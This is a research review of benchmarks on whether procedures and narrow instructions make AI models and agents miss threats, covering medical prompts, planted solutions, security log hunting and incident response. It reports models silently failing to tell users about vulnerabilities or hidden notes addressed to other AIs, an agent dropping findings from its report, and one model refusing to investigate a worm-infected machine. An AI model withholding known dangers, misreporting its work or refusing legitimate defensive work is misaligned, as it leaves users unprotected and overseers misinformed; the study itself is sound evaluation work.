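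| Model | Detailed work-up | Only the nodule | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–9% | 0–9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83–96% | 83–96% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that mentioned the urgent problem, as judged by two language models. The last three models saw only 24 of the descriptions, and the ranges for Gemini and Opus cover both narrow instructions. GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no answer, leaving only nine usable comparisons for the detailed work-up.

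Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o left out the urgent problem as often as its smaller version did, and GPT-5 left it out every time even though it reasons before it answers. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which mentioned the problem in 96% of cases even when the instruction forbade safety caveats and said that any would count as a failure. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give obedience and safety reporting in training, which outsiders can't check.

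The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could miss a warning at the end of a long one. Three weeks later, Shin had them read full answers from the two OpenAI models, and the rate for the detailed work-up rose from 8–9% to 19–20%. The gap was still about 80 points.

The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of procedure. If a narrow instruction improves performance on the requested task by 10 points but reduces it by 80 points on everything else, it lowers overall performance once more than 11% of threats fall outside the instruction. With the same gain and Opus 4.8's loss of 4 to 17 points, that threshold is between 37% and 71%.

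It was harder to stop the models from mentioning more conspicuous dangers. Shin also wrote 36 driving scenes in which the model had to report the status of the vehicle ahead while, for example, a child entered the road. The four models in the first part of the table mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of these scenes. When told to report only the vehicle ahead, they still mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33%.

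### Obedience or blindness

A model told to mention only the nodule is following instructions when it leaves out a collapsed lung. Shin replies that this is also true of people in inattentional blindness experiments, who miss the gorilla because somebody told them to count something else. But the researchers in the breast cancer experiment asked the radiologists directly afterwards, and most said they had seen no sign of the cancer. Shin did not ask the models a follow-up question in the same conversation, so they may have detected the problem without reporting it.

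The detailed work-up is the more informative condition because it doesn't forbid the models from reporting anything. A doctor who asked a colleague for a work-up of a nodule would also expect to hear about a collapsed lung. The OpenAI models produced the work-up about 90% of the time, so they would have scored well on a test that graded only the requested task.

An experiment with images comes closer to testing what models notice. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asked four models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything, including anything artificial. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of its descriptions and in none of its 22 rib counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 88% of its descriptions and 54% of its rib counts. A later check found that two of the 12 images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, but leaving these out barely changed the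 results.

This part of the study also measured false alarms. On images with nothing added, no model reported an artificial object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o reported one in 36% of the images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. There were few images, but the results show a drawback of open instructions that the text experiment could not show.

### Adding questions and adding a reader

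A request for a nodule work-up gives a model a task but no series of steps to follow. Shin came closer to testing a checklist by adding specific questions about the nodule to a general request for a report. The models always mentioned the urgent problem when the request included no questions, but almost never did when it included one.

Asking more questions didn't make the models omit the problem more often. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of cases, while the OpenAI models still never did. Answers averaged 1,770 characters with no questions, 189 with one and 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of instructions. A playbook that asks for a one-word verdict may therefore suppress warnings more than a longer one that asks for a full account, at least with some models.

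Shin also tried a remedy, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original description and GPT-4o mini's narrow report and asking it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the urgent problems in 24 cases, and Claude Sonnet caught them all.

The second model also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases with no urgent problem. It did not invent an emergency in any of the three. In one, for example, it disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule. But false alerts at that rate would be a burden wherever emergencies are rare. If ten of 1,000 scans showed an emergency, the model would raise about 124 false alerts to catch the ten, so about 7% of its alerts would be real. With only 24 cases, the actual rate of false alerts could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

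### Planted solutions

Shin's models could only answer a question about material they were given. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that chose their own steps. The researchers planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then checked whether the agent saw the solution and whether it used it.

They modified three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents do jobs on a Linux command line; in SWE-Bench Verified, they fix real bugs in public software; and in AppWorld, they do everyday chores, such as managing email, in simulated apps. In the first two benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

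Engländer and colleagues ran each task ten times. An agent "discovers" the solution if the file name or the command appears in the output of something it runs, and "interacts" with it if any of its own commands refers to it. Their measures, discovery@k and interaction@k, are the probabilities that this happens at least once in k attempts. If it happens in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

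1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If an agent uses the solution in four of ten attempts, interaction@1 is 40% and interaction@3 is 83%.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution (one attempt) | Used it (one attempt) | Tasks solved by gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
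| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | under 7% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning further trained on command-line tasks. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help page in 97.5% of attempts and called the command in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations.

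Repeated attempts helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of tasks, compared with only 5.3% on AppWorld. Running an agent several times can make up for occasional inattention, but it helps little with something the agent almost always ignores.

### Why the agents passed over it

The agents could use the solutions. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95% of attempts and solved 82% of the tasks. Agents on SWE-Bench Verified were no more likely to open the file when its name identified it as the solution to that specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

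Engländer and colleagues then had a language model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. In at least 96% of the SWE-Bench Verified attempts where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. The share was lower on Terminal-Bench, at 50% for gpt-oss-120b, which often mentioned the file but continued without using it. No agent said in any of these attempts that it suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in no more than 5% of them.

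In one AppWorld run, the agent listed the available apps, including "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and went straight to reading about the phone app, which was a reasonable next step in a task about messaging contacts. The phishing agent could also see the permission request, inside the link, but was checking something else.

### Tools, reasoning and prompts

Engländer and colleagues changed the agents' set-up to see what affected their use of the planted solution. Agents on SWE-Bench Verified solved more tasks but used the planted solution less when they had a file-editing tool as well as a basic command line. In one scaffold, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9% while its use of the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. The same happened with a second scaffold and with another model.

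They suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing, whereas one with only a command line has to look around first. Another possibility is that an agent with a better tool needs less help. But that can't fully explain the difference, because more reasoning effort also raised success, yet it made agents more likely to use the solution. With low, medium and high reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11%, 28% and 37% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, its use of the solution stayed near zero at every level.

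The wording of the prompt also mattered.

| Prompt for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench | Used the planted solution | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Plus "explore the environment first" | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Plus exploration and "be curious" | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Plus exploration and reflection after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Plus exploration and "investigate every file" | 37.1% | 44.5% |

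The most effective prompt was also the most procedural. It required the agent to examine every file it had discovered before starting the main task, and the agents in the main Terminal-Bench results already had this instruction. Telling the agent to be curious as well as to explore added less than one point. In the medical experiments, specific checklists also helped more than general reminders to think again. So a fixed step can widen what an agent looks at if it specifies where to look but not what to look for.

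A well-timed reminder worked even better. When Engländer and colleagues interrupted the agent just after it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. They could do this only because they knew when the file had appeared. In practice, a scaffold would have to repeat the question after every step, which would use more compute and might be less effective.

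Making an agent's behaviour more random made little difference. Language models have a "temperature" setting that controls how varied their choices are, and results were about the same at five settings from 0 to 1. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that present agents try varied actions without predicting how the environment will respond, so they cannot choose the action that would teach them most. A curious agent studying a new material would keep several hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguished between them. This is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves open whether a model might do something equivalent while working through a long context.

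### Habits that work like procedures

These results don't fit well with the simple claim that freedom makes agents notice more. The agents had no fixed sequence of steps and could open any file, but most of the time they didn't open the most useful one. If agents ignore threats as readily as they ignored these solutions, d may not be much higher than b in the break-even formula, and removing the procedure would gain little.

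The models may have learned the missing procedure in training. To test this, Engländer and colleagues trained copies of Command A Reasoning on successful runs from different kinds of tasks. On AppWorld, a copy trained only on AppWorld tasks used the planted solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for a copy trained on a broader range of command-line work. The figures for using it at least once in ten attempts were 27% and 42%.

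The narrow training improved routine performance. Without planted solutions, the copy trained on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld tasks on a single attempt, against 35% for the broadly trained copy. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy was slightly ahead, at 64% to 62%, probably because it tried a wider range of approaches. This resembles the trade-off in the formula, where a written procedure improves results on familiar problems but worsens them on unusual ones.

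Training on the same kind of task isn't harmful in itself. On SWE-Bench Verified, a copy trained on similar software tasks used the solution more often than the copy trained on command-line work, 21% of the time against 15%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn to ignore surprises because their training examples are expert runs in which every output fits the plan. The researchers tried three ways of training the habit out, including removing files partway through a run and putting them back, but none increased use of the solution.

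If an organisation took away an agent's playbook, the agent would still have these habits, and the organisation could not read them because nobody has written them down.

### How far planted solutions resemble threats

A planted solution helps with the agent's task, so the agent has a good reason to use it. A sign of an intrusion is usually irrelevant to the task, which might make agents even more likely to overlook it. But models also learn from a lot of text that intrusions are dangerous, so they might notice a suspicious login even if they overlook a file called "solution.sh".

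Agents may also have avoided the solution because using it would be cheating. Two findings count against this explanation: agents stated no suspicion, and they used the solution more often with more reasoning. But a model trained not to look up answers might skip the file without writing down why. If so, some of what looks like a lack of curiosity would be good behaviour, and an experiment that planted a warning instead of an answer would give a different result.

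The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. These could well do much better, since interaction rates on Terminal-Bench more than tripled between low and high reasoning, but the near-zero results on AppWorld are a reason for doubt.

### When the world doesn't match the plan

Other tests put a model in a situation where something unexpected has happened. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took recordings of agents at work, froze them just before a critical decision and asked various models for the next action. In one case, an agent had to send different login details to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. Its click on Mark's name had failed, so the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's details to Mike.

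When the environment changed unexpectedly or failed to change, models took actions that contradicted what was on the screen in 20.5% to 56.4% of cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the language model that judged the actions agreed with human reviewers only about 76% of the time, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the screen least often, but it was also the most easily distracted by irrelevant pop-ups, at 15%. Several weaker models ignored pop-ups completely. One model is not much evidence, but an agent that pays more attention to its surroundings may also react to more things that don't matter.

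Medical researchers have looked for a similar rigidity in diagnosis. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar approach keeps people from seeing a better one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) as having shown the effect in language models, and presents a larger test built from 5,383 pairs of patients covering 49 diseases.

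The two patients in each pair are nearly identical, but a few key details in the second point to a different disease. The score is the share of second patients who get the first patient's diagnosis, counting only pairs in which the model diagnosed the first patient correctly. Like Shin's scoring rule, this restriction separates rigidity from ignorance. Chen and colleagues report high rates of this error even among leading models. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the key details altogether. In most of the others, it mentioned them but either analysed them too little or explained them away.

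Some of these errors may be defensible, because most of the second patient's story still fits the original disease, and a pair could enter the test if only two of three language models agreed on the new diagnosis. But four doctors checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and accepted 96%. The models had no procedure to follow in this test, so this is more evidence that learned expectations can have the same effect as a procedure.

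### Copying a vulnerability

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested much newer models with a real danger. They removed a piece of code from real software projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions with the same task description. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check, such as a test that data fits in the space reserved for it. In the other, that check was missing.

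Agents wrote secure code an average of 35 percentage points less often across five models when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models to review the insecure code they had just written, without telling them what was wrong with it. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the vulnerability in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%.

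Before anyone asked, Opus 5.5 warned the user about the vulnerability in only 11.8% of cases, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. Unlike Shin's experiment, this one included a follow-up question, and the answers suggest that the agents usually knew enough to spot the problem. They may still not have noticed it while writing the code, since reviewing it gave them a second look. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the same question made agents find imaginary bugs in secure code, so the drawbacks of asking it every time are unknown.

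The experiment also tested an instruction somewhat like a procedure, which told agents to follow the project's existing structure and style. It widened the gap between the two versions for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

In a separate set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application beside finished ones. Telling them to follow the existing style made their code more secure if the neighbouring applications were secure and less secure if they weren't. Whether the instruction helps depends on how much of the existing code is secure, much as the value of a procedure depends on q. The warning against copying bugs weakened both effects, so it didn't simply make agents better at telling good examples from bad.

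Twenty tasks from five projects is a small sample, and the agents created the danger themselves. Still, this is the best evidence so far that an instruction to conform can make late-2026 models worse at handling a hazard the instruction doesn't mention.

### Seeing a threat and saying nothing

An agent can also recognise and avoid a threat without telling anyone. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026), four models did simple office tasks, such as checking a reservation on a shared message board. Some boards contained a note asking another AI system to do something harmful, such as cancelling the reservation and hiding the change.

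When the note was in plain text and the user hadn't asked about such things, the models told the user about a message for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. They mentioned a message of some kind in 36 sessions, 29 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol never mentioned it in 32 sessions. The models very rarely did what the notes asked and nearly always gave the right answer about the reservation or the invoice, so a user who looked only at the answer would not have known that somebody was trying to interfere.

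Guey and colleagues confirmed that in 11 sessions with plain-text notes, some of them harmless, the agent had understood the message but didn't tell the user. These are clear failures to report. In most of the other experiments, such failures can't be distinguished from failures to notice. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) covers agents that use written guidance to search for flaws in the Linux kernel. The failures it lists include a different kind, in which the agent altered or left out well-supported findings when it wrote the final report.

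The models' failure to mention plain-text notes nearly disappeared when the user added one sentence asking them to say if they came across messages addressed to other AI agents. They then reported the note in 127 of 128 sessions where it was harmful and in 116 of 128 where it was harmless, so a user would have to sort the dangerous notes from the rest.

That sentence described the threat in advance, so the procedure then covered it. This shows how easily a designer can add a threat to a procedure once somebody has thought of it. Guey and colleagues did not test a broader request, such as asking the agent to mention anything the user would want to know. That would be more useful against threats that nobody has thought of, but the weak effect of "be curious" on Engländer's agents suggests that it might not work as well.

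## Security benchmarks that guide agents or leave them to search

Most of the experiments on language models used stand-ins for attacks, such as a collapsed lung or a file called "solution.sh". Three benchmarks from 2026 use security tasks instead. CyberTeam either guides models through standard steps or gives them an open prompt. The Cyber Defense Benchmark gives agents a large database of logs to search without guidance. SecRespond has agents investigate hacked machines, sometimes with a written procedure.

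### CyberTeam's guided and unguided models

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark built from about 450,000 records in 23 sources, mostly vulnerability databases and threat reports. Its 30 tasks follow the stages of an investigation, from identifying the attacker and reconstructing events to judging urgency and choosing a response.

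In the guided condition, a model completes each task using some of nine standard modules. One module picks out names and addresses, another searches a store of documents, and a third summarises. To recommend a playbook, for example, the model retrieves documents and summarises them before it answers. The model still decides which tasks to do at each stage, so the workflow is looser than a fixed program.

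In the unguided condition, the same models got one of four prompts. Two included five or ten worked examples, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to explore several lines of reasoning and choose the best. The table gives GPT-5.1's scores on the five tasks in the final stage.

| Task | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the four prompts | Guided | Guided, without document search |
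|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a playbook | 90.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 |
| Adjust security settings | 81.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 71.8 |
| Write patch code | 77.6 | 77.6 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Suggest a patching tool | 91.4 | 91.4 | 98.2 | 77.6 |
| Find relevant advisories | 81.8 | 85.5 | 93.6 | 69.4 |

Scores are out of 100 but measure different things. For patch code, the score is the share of patches that pass a test. For playbooks, it is the share of cases with a correct playbook among the first ten suggestions.

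The guided version scored higher on all five tasks for all 11 models. With GPT-5.1, its lead over the best prompt ranged from 2.2 points on playbooks to 11.1 on patch code. The smallest lead for any model was half a point, when SevenLLM, a small security model, suggested patching tools. Meng and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning is necessary for defenders to rely on language models for threat hunting.

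### Structure or documents?

Besides structure, the guided models had a document search in all five tasks in the table. Meng and colleagues describe this search only as part of the guided workflow. The search covers vulnerability records, official advisories and threat reports, and can also query outside services. Its documents come from the same list of sources as the benchmark's questions, so a guided model may sometimes have been able to look up something close to the expected answer.

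One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. When asked how to respond to LockBit ransomware, GPT-5.1 with the step-by-step prompt gave generic advice about isolating machines and checking backups. The guided version retrieved a US government advisory on LockBit and gave specific advice. An analyst who has read the advisory will usually give better advice than one who hasn't, whether or not either follows a procedure.

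Meng and colleagues also tested the workflow with one module removed at a time. Without document search, GPT-5.1 scored below its best unguided prompt on all five tasks, by almost 29 points on playbooks. It also scored below that prompt on every task when either the summariser or the module that picks out names was removed. Later steps depend on what earlier ones produce, so a workflow with a missing part can do worse than no workflow at all. The drop without document search therefore doesn't show that the documents alone explain the workflow's results. To separate the effect of the workflow's structure from that of the documents, the researchers would have had to give the unguided models the same document search.

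This dependence between steps could make a guided model worse at handling unfamiliar threats. Meng and colleagues found that the name-extraction module often missed malware and other items written in unusual formats, and that these errors carried over into identifying the attacker and planning a response.

The best evidence in CyberTeam that structure itself helps comes from an earlier stage, reconstructing the order of events. That task has no document search of its own, and guidance improved GPT-5.1's score on it by more than 20 points over prompts for step-by-step or branching reasoning. The gain was smaller on self-contained tasks, such as recognising that an attacker had gained extra privileges. So a fixed sequence probably helps when each step needs the result of the one before.

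The comparison provides much less evidence about open-ended agents, because the unguided condition was only a prompt. An open-ended agent would have had the same tools as the guided model and chosen when to use them. It could have read an advisory, noticed an unfamiliar file name and searched for it.

CyberTeam also doesn't measure what happens outside the procedure. Its tasks come mainly from records of known threats, and every task has modules assigned to it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that following procedures strictly can limit flexibility with zero-day threats, which is partly why they left their models some freedom. They say the benchmark partly tests for new threats because it includes recent vulnerabilities that don't appear in the worked examples, but such vulnerabilities can still fall under a task with a suitable module.

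CyberTeam gives a rough estimate of a − c in the break-even formula, which is the procedure's gain on covered threats, but the document search probably inflates that estimate. It doesn't estimate b or d, the detection rates for uncovered threats.

### Searching logs without hints

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, by contrast, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) leave the agent to search on its own. They hid recordings of 106 real attack procedures in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, shifting the times and disguising the names so that models couldn't rely on having seen the recordings before. The agent writes its own database queries and has to flag the exact times of malicious events. It gets no leading questions and isn't told how many events to find.

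Five models attempted 26 simulated campaigns that together included 105 of the procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no model found them all in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic, which is the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue's term for an attacker's broad aim, such as stealing passwords or moving to other machines. Claude Opus 4.6 met that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models met it for none.

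A larger run with 11 models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, according to the security conference Black Hat MEA. It found 4.49% of the events at an average of $17.98 per run, while GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* lists the newer Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that did no better.

Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, instead emphasises that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the evidence for each tactic in this run. Both figures can be right if a few tactics produce most of the malicious records, because an agent could then do fairly well on the other tactics and still miss nearly all of the individual events. The 46% is arguably closer to what a defender needs, since one suspicious record can be enough to start an investigation, but the agents still missed whole categories of attack.

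These results are a serious problem for the idea that a capable model needs no guidance. But they don't show that guided agents would do better, because the benchmark has no guided condition. Kumar, the chief executive of Simbian, which sells a guided system, says that language models need a "sophisticated harness" and that Simbian has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems with some of these techniques. Accuracy on customers' cases isn't comparable with the share of malicious events found in a log. If 90% of reported emails are harmless, an agent that closes every ticket is 90% accurate but misses every malicious email.

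The attacks weren't new, either. Chona and colleagues derived the correct answers from Sigma rules, a public format for signatures used to search logs. A conventional detector using those rules would presumably match many of the same events, though perhaps also a lot of harmless ones. The agents therefore failed on attacks that existing procedures cover, which is evidence about c more than d.

The rules of the test caused some of the difficulty. According to Black Hat MEA, agents got a short briefing on the threat and could make at most 50 queries. But some stopped before using them all because they believed they had finished. A short procedure in the scaffold might help by requiring the agent to look for evidence of every tactic before it finishes, without telling it what the evidence looks like.

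### When someone supplies the question

Models do much better when someone asks them a specific question about an attack. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 31 public competition questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agents could search the logs freely, but the questions specified what to find, and 23 of them included background from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points.

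That figure probably overstates how well agents investigate, because the competition dates from 2017 and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. The questions in Wu, Velazco and colleagues' newer *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2026) were harder. Agents started from an alert and had to trace its connections through 57 tables of logs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 out of 1, including partial credit for intermediate findings.

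The contrast with the Cyber Defense Benchmark is large, though the models, logs and scoring all differ. It suggests that agents often know how to follow a lead but are poor at deciding what to look for. A procedure can supply leads, but the agent may then follow no others.

Letting an agent search more doesn't necessarily help. Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model made 4,938 tool calls over the whole test, while Opus 4.8 made 603 and scored far higher.

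### SecRespond and the silent traces

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have only some of the leads. They broke into ten cloud machines of their own and saved a copy of each disk. They arranged the attacks so that 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, while the rest left only traces on the disk. An agent received the disk copy, the alerts and the results of routine security scans, and had to reconstruct the attack and write a plan to repair the machine.

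Three language models served as judges and scored the reports of 23 models against 280 checkpoints. For detection, an agent earned one point for finding a problem, one for citing evidence and one for explaining the cause correctly. A security expert independently scored a sample, and those scores were nearly always within one point of the judges' scores.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 72.4%, the average of 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for the repair plan. But it refused on safety grounds to investigate a machine with a self-spreading worm, and Wang and colleagues left that machine out of its average. For a company with a worm on its network, a refusal is as bad as a missed detection, and counting it as zero would have lowered the model's score to about 65%, behind six other models.

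Agents usually found what the alerts pointed to. Across all models, they earned an average of 75.4% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and network addresses. They earned 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker return after a restart or cleanup. These mechanisms often draw little attention because they are stored in places such as login scripts and scheduled task lists.

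On one machine, the attacker got in through Log4Shell. Alerts flagged the break-in, a cryptocurrency miner and a malicious scheduled task, among other things. The attacker had also added a login key and planted a script that ran at every login, but no alert flagged either. Only models in OpenAI's GPT series found these two. A company that relied on the other models' reports would have removed the miner and left the attacker with a working key.

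The agents could have searched the whole disk, just as the agents in the planted-solution experiments could have opened the file. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to respond to the clues they are given instead of investigating the system. This is plausible, but no agent worked without alerts, so the benchmark can't show that the alerts drew attention away from the silent traces. The silent traces may just be harder to find. The scores also don't separate alerted traces from silent ones, and some of the persistence mechanisms set off alerts.

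Wang and colleagues also ran a commercial scanner on the same disks. It follows a rigid procedure, comparing the contents with lists of known malware, vulnerable software and unsafe settings. It earned 43.6% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and addresses but only 2.1% for persistence mechanisms, where even the weakest agent earned 38.4%. As with Snort, this result shows how large the gaps in a fixed set of checks can be, but not whether following those checks would make a capable agent overlook more.

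### The same agents with a written procedure

One part of SecRespond comes close to answering that question. Wang and colleagues wrote a procedure setting out the general routines an incident-response team uses to investigate threats and organise repairs, along with report templates. It contained no answers for any of the ten machines. They gave it to several of the models and compared the results with those from the original runs.

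The procedure mostly helped, and the largest gains were in the repair plans. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, so with the procedure it found some that it had missed when it chose its own steps. This fits the planted-solution results, in which telling agents to examine every file worked better than telling them to be curious.

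The same result shows that a procedure can cover a threat that sets off no alert. For example, it covers a backdoor that triggers no alert if it tells the agent to check the places where attackers usually hide backdoors.

For GLM-5.1, however, the procedure reduced detection by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues think these attacks probably left traces outside the categories listed in the procedure, and that the model stopped when it reached the end of the list. If so, the model failed in the way critics of rigid procedures describe, even though it was free to continue.

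Wang and colleagues attribute the falls to the broad scope of the attacks on both machines, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. Elsewhere they list one of the machines, which the attacker entered through the container software Docker, among the simpler cases. GLM-5.1 had also done unusually well on both machines without the procedure. Its 82.5% on one of them was the highest score of all 23 models, so a second attempt would probably have scored lower even without the procedure.

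The 20-point gain and the 12-point loss don't give a reliable break-even point, because they come from different models and the loss is an average over everything on one machine, including traces that the procedure covered. Using them in the break-even formula would make the procedure seem worthwhile unless more than about 62% of threats were uncovered. But if a third of the traces were uncovered and the procedure made no difference to the rest, a 12-point loss overall would mean a 36-point loss on the uncovered ones, and the break-even share would be about 36%.

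### Three designs compared

| | Guidance | Were the threats covered? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTeam | Standard modules with document search, or a prompt alone | Mostly known threats, with modules for every task | Quality of answers |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A short briefing, with no guided condition | Known attacks, but no procedure to cover them | Share of malicious events found |
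| SecRespond | Alerts for part of each attack, and a written procedure in some runs | Probably a mixture, but the scores don't separate them | Points for detection and for repair plans |

CyberTeam and SecRespond both found that guidance usually improves results, and the Cyber Defense Benchmark found that agents without guidance did badly. None of the three reports how a procedure affects the detection of threats it doesn't cover.

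SecRespond also can't measure how often an agent would report an intrusion on a clean machine, because all ten of its machines had been hacked. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SIR-Bench* for an agent they built at Amazon. It recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alerts. If 900 of 1,000 alerts were false, the agent would confirm about 239 of them and catch about 97 of the 100 real attacks, so only about 29% of the attacks it reported would be real.

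Begimher and colleagues also tried to distinguish investigation from repeating the alert by counting the relevant findings that the agent had to discover for itself. It averaged 5.67 such findings per case. This measure is useful for the question in this report, but they tested only one agent and did not compare a fixed procedure with free investigation.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would run the same model with and without a procedure, on threats the procedure covers and threats it omits, keeping everything else the same. This would give all four detection rates in the break-even formula.

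Uncovered threats may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to the procedure, so the researchers should vary which threats are covered. In the phishing example, they could give half of the guided agents a playbook for stolen passwords and the other half a playbook for malicious app permissions, then have every agent investigate both kinds of attack. Each attack would be covered for one group of guided agents and uncovered for the other, as the illnesses were in Kämmer's experiment with medical students.

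A written procedure also contains knowledge that could help an agent that ignores the order of the steps. The open-ended agent should therefore get the same information as background notes, without being told to follow the steps. CyberTeam could have separated the benefit of its fixed steps from the benefit of its documents by doing the equivalent.

The guided condition should have two versions, one with the steps in code and one with the steps in the prompt. In the prompt version, the researchers would also have to record whether the agent followed the steps. A third version could let the agent search freely after finishing the procedure.

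The test also needs many harmless cases to measure false alarms. For each missed threat, the researchers should check whether the agent opened the relevant record, and then ask it directly whether that record showed anything suspicious. Its answer would distinguish threats it couldn't recognise from threats it could recognise but didn't report.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than SecRespond, but not enormous. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 90 threats in each condition to detect a drop from 50% to 30% in the share of threats outside the procedure that agents find, and nearly 400 to detect a drop from 50% to 40%. Testing each of 90 threats with a procedure that covers it, with one that omits it and with no procedure would take 270 runs. At $18 a run, the cost of Opus 4.6 in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, those runs would cost about $5,000, and the harmless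 cases would add to that. Building 90 realistic attacks would cost much more.

Recent benchmarks contain some of the necessary parts. *SIR-Bench* has 794 test cases, including false alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) studies how to organise an agent's reasoning when it sorts alerts from both attacks and routine activity. It criticises earlier automation for following a predefined procedure that doesn't adapt to what remains unresolved. But its agents judge alerts, so they never see an attack that raises none. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave 11 models very little scaffolding in order to measure what they could do by themselves.

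These tests also used models that are no longer the newest. Kassianik and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the other benchmarks mostly used older ones. Models from the autumn, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, may be much better at searching without hints. That would raise d, and perhaps c, so the case for a procedure could weaken even if its effect on attention stayed the same.

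Wang and colleagues could get a first answer from the data they already have. Someone who hadn't seen the results could mark each of the 280 checkpoints as covered or uncovered by the written procedure. The team could then compare each model's scores on the two groups, with and without the procedure. If GLM-5.1 lost its points mainly on the uncovered checkpoints, their explanation would be much more convincing.

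## Software benchmarks of fixed pipelines and free agents

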